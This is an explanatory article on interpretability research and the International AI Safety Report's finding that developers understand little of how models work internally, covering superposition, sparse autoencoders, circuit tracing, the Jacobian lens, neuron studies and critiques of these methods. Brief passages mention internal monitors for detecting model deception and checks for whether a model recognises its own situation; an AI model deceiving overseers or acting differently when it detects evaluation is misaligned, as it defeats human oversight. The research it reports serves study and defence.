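# Developers' limited understanding of how general-purpose AI models work internally

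## What the 2025 report found, and why trained models are hard to read

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task. The best known are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write code, translate, answer questions and, increasingly, act as agents that carry out long jobs with little supervision. Developers write a training procedure rather than the rules the model follows. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters (or weights), the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The resulting model often works very well, but training produces no explanation of how it works. Interpretability research tries to provide one by studying what happens inside a model and describing it in terms people can understand.

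The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists six technical obstacles to managing the risks of AI. The third is that developers "understand little about how their models operate internally". The report grew out of the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Ninety-six experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio produced the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations nominated its advisory panel. The report summarises evidence and recommends no policies.

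### What the finding claims

The 2025 report's summary box says that developers and scientists cannot yet explain why a model produces a given output, or what most of its internal components do. In the body of the report, Bengio and his co-authors were slightly milder and credited developers with "a minimal ability" to explain why a model made one decision over another.

The other claim is that computer scientists cannot guarantee that a system will not do a particular thing, for example that a chatbot will never help anyone build a bomb. The summary box goes further and rules out even approximate safety guarantees. Bengio and his co-authors thought it unclear whether learning to interpret models could ever make guarantees possible, and allowed that modern systems may be too complex for them. They still expected a deeper understanding to be useful in other ways.

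The 2025 report attributes this limited understanding to the fact that a model's abilities are learned, not designed. An automatic algorithm adjusts billions of parameters, millions of times over, until the model's output matches the training data. Understanding the result is therefore more like understanding a brain or a living cell than an aeroplane or a power plant. The report contrasts this with a web search engine, which is also huge and complicated, but whose developers can explain what individual lines and files of code are for and investigate why the system found a particular result. (The contrast is imperfect, since search companies now use trained networks for part of the work.) Programmers write each line of code for a reason that can be recovered, whereas no one chooses the individual parameters of a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by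 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The training procedure scores the output, so a tangled set of parameters that gives the right output scores as well as a tidy one.

### From text to the next word

People know in full detail what operations a language model performs. Given the input "The capital of France is", the program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks each one up in a table that holds one list of numbers, called a vector, per token. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large model from a Korean government project that has a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens, with a vector of 7,168 numbers for each. At this stage, the vector for "is" is the same in every sentence.

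The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 61 of them in A.X K2. Each layer does two things.

The first is attention, which moves information between positions in the text. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by matrices of parameters to produce three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at "is" with the keys at "France", "capital" and the other positions so far, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. Each layer of A.X K2 has 64 attention heads that carry out this process in parallel.

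The second is a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original length. In the original design the function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number the function outputs is the activation of one neuron. More generally, activations are all the numbers a model computes in turning an input into an output. They change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

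Both parts add their result to the vector they started from. If h is the vector that enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ enters the next layer. After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. With luck "Paris" comes out on top. The program appends it to the text and the whole computation starts again for the next token.

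This additive design gives researchers a place to start. Barez and colleagues explain that the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything that each attention and MLP block has added. In A.X K2, that makes 122 contributions that researchers can examine separately. But each contribution depends on the running total of all those before it, so researchers can separate them and still not know what any of them does. The model's size adds to the difficulty. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, of which about 33 billion are used to process any one token, and its published dimensions imply more than 31 million MLP neurons.

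Trained models are hard to read even when their weights are public, because the numbers inside them have no labels. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Anyone with enough hardware can print every parameter, and every activation for any input. But if some neuron in layer 40 had an activation of 3.1 at the word "is", a reader could not tell from that number what the activation meant.

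Researchers need two kinds of evidence to give a neuron a meaning. Barez and colleagues use the example of a neuron for the concept "blue". Its activation should be large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and forcing the activation up or down should push the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons fail this test because they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property researchers call polysemanticity. If every neuron passed the test for one concept, reading a model would be laborious but straightforward. Brains show something similar to polysemanticity. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) describe a human neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and turned out to respond to her co-star Lisa Kudrow as well.

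### More features than neurons

For this reason, most interpretability researchers instead look for features, which are patterns in the activations, usually spread over many neurons, that stand for something a person can name. Superposition is a leading explanation for why features don't match individual neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argued that a network can store more features than it has neurons if it lets them overlap, and that this is useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. For example, most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, so a neuron reserved for him would almost always be inactive.

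The smallest useful case has three features and two neurons. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use colours. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the centre of a circle, 120 degrees apart:

- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The two numbers are the activations of the two neurons. The model stores a colour mixture by multiplying each colour's arrow by the amount of that colour and adding the results. It reads a colour back by taking the dot product of the stored pair with that colour's arrow (multiplying the first numbers together, multiplying the second numbers together, and adding the two products), then applying ReLU, which sets negative results to zero.

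| What is on | The two neurons | Readout for red, green, blue | After cutting off negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Green | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Red and green | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red, and green at half strength | 0.75, 0.43 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one colour is on, the overlap between arrows produces only negative errors, which the cut removes, so two neurons can store any of the three features and recover it perfectly. When two are on, each arrow partly cancels the other, and both colours come out at half strength. If red is fully on and green only half on, this readout misses green entirely, although the stored pair still differs from that of any pure red. When all three are on, the arrows cancel, and white looks the same as black.

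To someone who doesn't know the arrows and looks only at the first neuron, an activation of 0.5 could mean red at half strength, red with green, or red with blue. The neuron has no meaning of its own. They can identify which colour is on only by reading both neurons together along the right directions, and researchers studying a real model don't start out knowing those directions or even how many there are.

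Larger networks have far more room for this. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly so grows exponentially with n. The readout in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues is the one above with one addition, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists the features, W holds their arrows, and b is a constant, usually a little below zero, that cancels small positive errors. The constant also shrinks the true values, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes. For example, a b of −0.05 removes overlaps of up to 0.05 but turns a feature of strength 1 into 0.95.

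Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied how many features can be on at once before the readout fails, using features that are simply on or off. They proved that, for certain sets of arrows spread out as evenly as possible, the readout identifies exactly which features are on, whatever the combination, up to a number of the order of √d, where d is the number of neurons. For a vector as long as A.X K2's, √d is about 85, but this is only the rough scale of the limit. If features switch on at random and a rare failure is acceptable, the limit rises to the order of d/log n, where n is the total number of features.

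None of this proves that large models work this way. Elhage and colleagues did show that superposition can arise in training without being built in. They trained tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were almost always on, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was off 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four in opposing pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. But they also thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and they point to work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Researchers also disagree about how many single neurons are readable, as the next section discusses.

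Even after identifying the features a layer stores, developers would still have to work out what the next layer does with them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* treats these as separate problems. For some families of simple logical tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs only to store them.

### The evidence behind the finding, and the wording a year later

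In this passage, Bengio and his co-authors made the general point that models represent information across neurons "in a highly distributed way", without mentioning superposition. Most of their citations, nineteen of them, concern the unreliability of the tools. Five describe sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. These papers are among the field's best-known successes, but they are cited here as examples of methods that need "major simplifying assumptions". They assume that activations are sums of a few fixed arrows, much as in the colour example. Another group of references supports the statement that explanations can mislead. It includes demonstrations of "interpretability illusions" in language models, as well as a review of governance tools and an essay on the limits of transparency, neither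 of which is an experiment on models. The rest concern methods that failed basic sanity checks or proved unhelpful in uses such as editing a model's behaviour. Some of these references are old for the field. The best-known sanity checks date from 2018 and concern heat maps that mark the important parts of an input. Only one reference supports the claim about guarantees.

In a shorter passage on the subject in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, Bengio (2024) called techniques for explaining a model's outputs "severely limited". The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, covers the subject in a section on gaps in scientific understanding.

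| Point | Bengio, January 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Developers "understand little about how their models operate internally" | "Model outputs cannot yet be reliably explained" |
| Tracing an output | Developers and scientists "cannot yet explain" it | Researchers "often cannot trace" it back to the input |
| Internal components | No one can explain what most of them do | It is hard to isolate which ones cause a given behaviour |
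| Misleading results | Techniques "can be misleading" | Techniques "can be misleading if used incorrectly" |
| Assurance | Not "even approximate safety guarantees" | No "robust, quantifiable assurances" against specific harmful behaviours |

Each of these changes softens the claim. The most important is the addition of "if used incorrectly", which puts the fault with the user. The earlier text left open that a careful user could go wrong too. Dropping "even approximate" leaves room for a rough assurance that no one can quantify. Bengio and colleagues also removed the comparison with brains and cells, the mention of the search engine, and the sentence on failed uses. In their place, they contrasted AI with mature safety-critical industries, whose systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, and added that the lack of explanations makes it harder to design oversight and to assign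 liability when a system causes harm.

The core of the diagnosis is unchanged, in places word for word. Current techniques are still unreliable and still need major simplifying assumptions, because information is highly distributed across neurons.

The 2026 edition also assesses interpretability as a working safeguard. In a table of technical safeguards, Bengio and colleagues write that interpretability and verification tools allow more confident judgements of safety, but that current methods are rarely competitive in practice. They write that monitors of a model's internal computation could detect deception efficiently but lack robustness and reliability. They also report that Anthropic began analysing model internals in 2025 for signs that a model recognises its own situation. Such analysis was still uncommon and little used in production systems, and experts disagreed considerably about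 its promise.

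## The case that models can be understood from the inside

Many of the researchers most confident that models are becoming understandable work at Anthropic or at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability. They now have several ways to translate activations into words or diagrams, and they can test a translation by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as the translation implies it should. Their case has grown since January 2025, when the leading tool was the sparse autoencoder.

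### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores features as overlapping arrows, as in the colour example, researchers have to recover the arrows from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. Call the activation vector x. The encoder turns x into a much longer list f, with one number for each candidate feature:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

The decoder tries to rebuild the original from that list:

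x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is one arrow, dᵢ, and fᵢ is the amount of it to add. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every feature in use, with a weight λ that the researchers choose. Without the arrow's length ‖dᵢ‖ in the penalty, the network could keep the penalty small by pairing tiny values of f with very long arrows. The loss doesn't measure what the features mean, so researchers have to label them afterwards.

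In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's middle-tier commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on a layer about halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Many features had a recognisable meaning that held across languages, and some also responded to images, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held its activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

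Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that the rebuilt activations left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the originals unexplained, and that about 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary never activated in a large sample of text.

The penalty can also distort the dictionary. In the colour example, red and green together give the pair (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with the right arrows can rebuild this as one unit of red plus one of green, with a penalty of 2λ. If it adds a "yellow" arrow pointing straight at (0.5, 0.87), it gets the same result with a penalty of λ. When red and green often occur together, training will therefore favour a yellow feature, even if the model only handles red and green. So a feature that people can name may be an artefact of the penalty.

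### Tracing a circuit

A dictionary of features for one layer doesn't show how the model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on that problem. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described a "replacement model", in which a more readable network replaces the MLPs. This network, called a cross-layer transcoder, is like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLPs' output instead of copying its own input. Each of its features reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

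For any one prompt, the researchers hold the attention weights at the values the real model used, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong. The effect of one feature on a later one is then the first feature's activation times a fixed weight. They draw these effects as a graph, remove the weak connections, and group similar features by hand.

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for "capital" activated a group that raises the probability of naming a capital city. This group and the Texas features together activated features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and put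 in features for California taken from another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento", which would not be expected if it had only memorised Dallas and Austin as a pair.

This is good evidence that Haiku took the intermediate step, but it covers only one short sentence. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the error terms stand for computation that nobody has explained. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so a graph cannot show why the model attended to one word over another. Anthropic described the method as shedding light on "a part of what happens". A person needed hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

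### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder replaces the diagram with ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced it in May 2026. It uses three copies of the same language model:

1. The target model, which stays frozen, processes some text and supplies an activation h.
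2. The verbaliser takes h and writes a passage of text about it.
3. The reconstructor sees only that passage and produces a new activation ĥ.

The rebuilding score improves as the reconstruction, ĥ, gets closer to the original activation, h. Training relies on this score because nobody knows the correct description of an activation. It improves the verbaliser and reconstructor together, using reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for passages from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the passages, which contain little information early in training, become more informative as the score rises, although the score does not directly reward this.

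In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, and the passages gave "rabbit" as the planned rhyme before the model wrote it. When an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages for no obvious reason, the passages helped researchers find the training data responsible. Anthropic has since used the method in pre-release safety audits.

The passages can also be false. In one published case, the verbaliser's output included a claim that the text contained phrases like "Wearing my white jacket", but no such phrases appeared in the text. A reader can catch that kind of error by checking the transcript, but has no equivalent record for checking claims about the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore reads the passages for recurring themes, puts little weight on single claims, and looks for confirmation from independent methods.

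Such errors are unsurprising because the training objective measures whether the whole passage helps a second network find the right vector. An invented jacket barely lowers the score if the rest of the passage is close, and might even raise it if it suggests the right kind of scene. The method is also limited by the computation it needs. The verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so explaining a single layer over a 10,000-token transcript would take millions of tokens.

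### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published a way to translate activations into words with much less computation, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method, called the Jacobian lens, doesn't need a second model. For each layer, it identifies which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

Suppose someone nudges one number in the vector at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vectors at t and at every later position t′. For small nudges the relationship is close to linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, records how much each final number moves for each number nudged. The researchers computed these matrices on a thousand prompts and averaged them:

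J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over positions t, later positions t′ ≥ t, and prompts

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The few tokens with the highest scores are the readout. J_ℓ is an average over prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes what the activation stands for with how that prompt uses it. An older technique, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and applies the last step directly. It agrees with the Jacobian lens in the last several layers but does worse in earlier ones, where the model encodes things differently.

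Some readouts are words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The answer changed to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap made the predicted new answer rank first 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

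Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the numbers, which fits a model that identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. If the "spider" direction had the number 8 mixed into it, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The lens showed a longer sequence in Opus 4.5 on "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", with 21, 42 and 49 appearing in successively later layers.

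The model can also use the same direction to answer different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. Across 16 question types, swaps like this worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked most often for countries and least often for number words. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

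The lens directions account for at most 10 per cent of the activation's variance in any layer, and about 25 of them are meaningfully active at a time. The researchers argue that this small part is mainly responsible for the model's reporting and reasoning. To test this, they found directions for concepts without using the lens and split each into the part that lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. They swapped each part separately in two tasks, one where the model names an item it has "thought of" and one with two-step questions like the spider example.

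| What the researchers swapped | Naming task: new item in top five answers | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The lens part of the independent direction | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of a typical direction in the naming task, and roughly 10 to 15 per cent in the two-step questions. The last row matters most for the argument because it shows that when the remainder had an effect, it worked almost entirely by changing the lens part further along.

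This result also limits what the lens can tell a developer, because much of what a model does seems not to pass through these directions. In one test, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at the right width, but the lens showed a number for the line's length only when the researchers asked the model about it. A concept missing from the readout may therefore still guide the output, which is a serious gap if a developer wants to use the lens to rule something out.

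The researchers call the lens approximate and incomplete. It has directions only for single-token concepts, though they propose extensions for phrases. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, but the model may hold readable content there that the lens misses.

### Single neurons

Researchers use these four methods to look for meaning across many neurons at once, which fits the 2025 report's premise that information is highly distributed. Several studies in 2026 returned to single neurons and found them easier to interpret than that premise suggests.

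Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons it takes to carry out a simple task in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The task was to choose the right form of a verb: "The parents" needs "are", while "The parent" needs "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activation. If m is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms, then

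faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. Removing it from an otherwise intact model should bring the same ratio down to 0. About 200 neurons came close on both counts, out of roughly 459,000 in the model. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

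Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used the vector that an MLP outputs, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the activations just before that matrix, and their circuits were about a hundred times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example, on a different model and without a transcoder. The tracing returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku using very different tools, including Dallas, Texas and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. Over a set of 50 such questions, turning a single neuron up or down was usually enough to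 make the model name the state instead of its capital. However, the researchers chose those 23 neurons for their clear descriptions, and they write that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped to find some of the first examples of neurons with unrelated meanings, and now thinks the field misread them. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons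 interpretable, by its most generous measure.

Cammarata's explanation is that neurons grow by extending what they already do. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it responded to unrelated things. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. The 90 per cent figure depends on the auditor's judgement about how many weak activations to count and what qualifies as "one thing". A neuron that responds to Donald Trump responds more weakly to MAGA hats, for example, and auditors could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as one thing.

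*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, avoids some of this difficulty by looking at what a neuron does to the output. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the running total, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires both for a password-cracking program and for a question about a Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, although the inputs seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They read the neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, so this result depends on the lens being accurate.

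Shone and Dunlap also tested directly whether information is spread across many neurons, by switching off neurons involved in recalling a fact. They usually had to switch off many before the model got the fact wrong, so the information is spread out. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. The 2025 report treated the spread of information as a reason to doubt that it is legible, but these results indicate that the two questions are separate.

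In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many small expert networks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. A judge model given a written description of a neuron could distinguish a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is easier than distinguishing it from a closely related passage, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

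inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then applied the same 2.9 per cent allowance to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. The number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the larger model has so many more neurons. This puts the 200 neurons of Arora and colleagues in perspective. A few hundred can settle one grammatical choice, while keeping a large model's general predictions almost intact takes hundreds of thousands at every token.

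The strong form of the premise, that single neurons are too mixed to mean anything, now looks wrong for most MLP neurons in the models studied so far. It may still hold for the vectors that pass between layers. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in those vectors, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. The 2025 report's criticism of simplifying assumptions also still applies, though the assumptions have changed. Neuron studies need no learned dictionary, but they discard weak activations, treat nonlinear steps as linear when choosing which neurons matter, and rely on short machine-written descriptions.

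Readable neurons are also not always the best tool for practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

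## The case that internal explanations are not yet reliable

Much of the evidence that researchers can understand a model's internal workings comes from changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as their explanation implies. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento" after researchers replaced its activations for Texas with those for California. Sceptics accept that such changes happen, but argue that an intervention can succeed even when the explanation behind it is false, that explanations miss important parts of the computation, and that even a good explanation may not help in practice. Some of their evidence predates January 2025, so it was available for the first *International AI Safety Report*.

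### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

Researchers call this test activation patching. They save an activation from the model's run on one input and substitute it for the corresponding activation during a run on another. They can also replace only the part of the activation that lies along one direction. They often find that direction by training, which searches for the one whose replacement best produces the output they want.

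Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a network with three neurons to show how this can mislead. For an input x, the activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so y always equals x. Only the third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

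Suppose the network is processing the input 1, with activations (1, 0, 1), and someone patches in the input 5, with activations (5, 0, 5), along the direction halfway between the first two neurons. The first neuron differs by 4 between the two inputs. The patch splits this difference equally, adding 2 to each of the first two neurons, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the right output for the input 5, but the patch didn't change the third neuron, which normally carries the input to the output. It turned on the second neuron, which the network doesn't normally use.

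Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model was given a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then gives some milk to someone. It completed the sentence with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier research had traced how the model does this and found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that MLP and another in the vector that layer 8 passes on. They patched between sentences that give the two names in opposite orders. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A figure of 100 per cent means the preference is gone on average, and a negative figure means it grew.

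| What they patched | In the layer-8 MLP | In the vector after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction, without the part that later steps ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Many such parts can exist because the MLP's second matrix turns 3,072 neurons into only 768 numbers. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The direction in the vector after layer 8 was much more reliable. They therefore recommend patching at bottlenecks like this one, which no earlier component can bypass. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) followed that advice.

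In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the training method being criticised. They applied the test in the table's second row to the toy network's third neuron, which everyone agrees carries the signal. With the part that the output ignores removed, patching from 1 to 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a sound explanation. They also noted that the patches in GPT-2's MLP layers changed the model's actual answer at most 4.2 per cent of the time, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in preference still matters because several components usually contribute to one answer.

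Wu and colleagues are right about the second row, but the third row doesn't depend on that test. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, made the comparison with the whole activation into a general check. They proved that if an activation is split into parts at right angles to each other, then, to a first approximation,

effect of the whole = effect of the learned part + effect of the rest

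Changing part of a model's internal state can have a larger effect than changing the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. When a small Qwen model judged film reviews, changing a learned direction in its last internal state moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire state, so the rest must have moved it back by about twice the effect of the full replacement. The usual objective for training such directions keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared, a result that held across fourteen models. By this measure, even the sounder direction in GPT-2 has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7 per cent against 123.6 per cent for the whole vector.

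Later work has confirmed the core of the 2023 criticism and offered a partial fix. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) extended the criticism by showing that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike those the model normally computes. These activations can be harmless, or they can trigger hidden circuits that appear to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) built cases in which the misleading interventions are known, and used them to score methods for detecting misleading interventions.

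None of this overturns the Texas swap or the spider and ant swap. The researchers didn't train those directions to make the swaps succeed, so such training can't have inflated the results. But a swapped activation could still be one the model would never produce by itself.

### Scores that random networks can match

A large sparse autoencoder has too many features for people to label, so researchers have a language model describe each one. They score each description by how well a model can use it to predict where the feature activates. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether a high score shows that the feature reflects something the model being studied learned.

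Researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters. As a control, they also ran the trained models with a new random vector for every token, so that a repeated word was represented differently each time. For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features and then judged whether marked words activated them.

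In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were also often similar for the trained and random versions. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smallest models.

A likely reason is that a random network still turns each word into a distinctive pattern. A feature that activates only on the word "river" is easy to describe and predict, and a network can produce it without learning anything. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few. The trained models had learned more abstract features, but the common scores didn't reflect this.

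The 2018 sanity checks behind the 2025 report's finding had revealed a similar problem in image models, where some heat maps hardly depended on whether the network had been trained. Heap and colleagues extend that criticism to a newer tool. Without the same test on a random network, it is also hard to know how much of the 95 per cent accuracy that Tigges and colleagues reported for descriptions of neurons reflects learning.

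### What the dictionaries miss

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that an autoencoder feature can activate correctly on most examples but fail to activate on some where it should. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" as two arrows of length 1 at right angles. Whenever "short" is active, "starts with S" should be too. If the autoencoder represents them separately, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A single arrow that combines them rebuilds the activation equally well, and its length is √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours an autoencoder that puts the S information into the "short" feature and keeps the "starts with S" feature off for that word. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

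In a toy setting with four features, an autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature could occur only alongside another, the more general feature stopped activating exactly when both were present.

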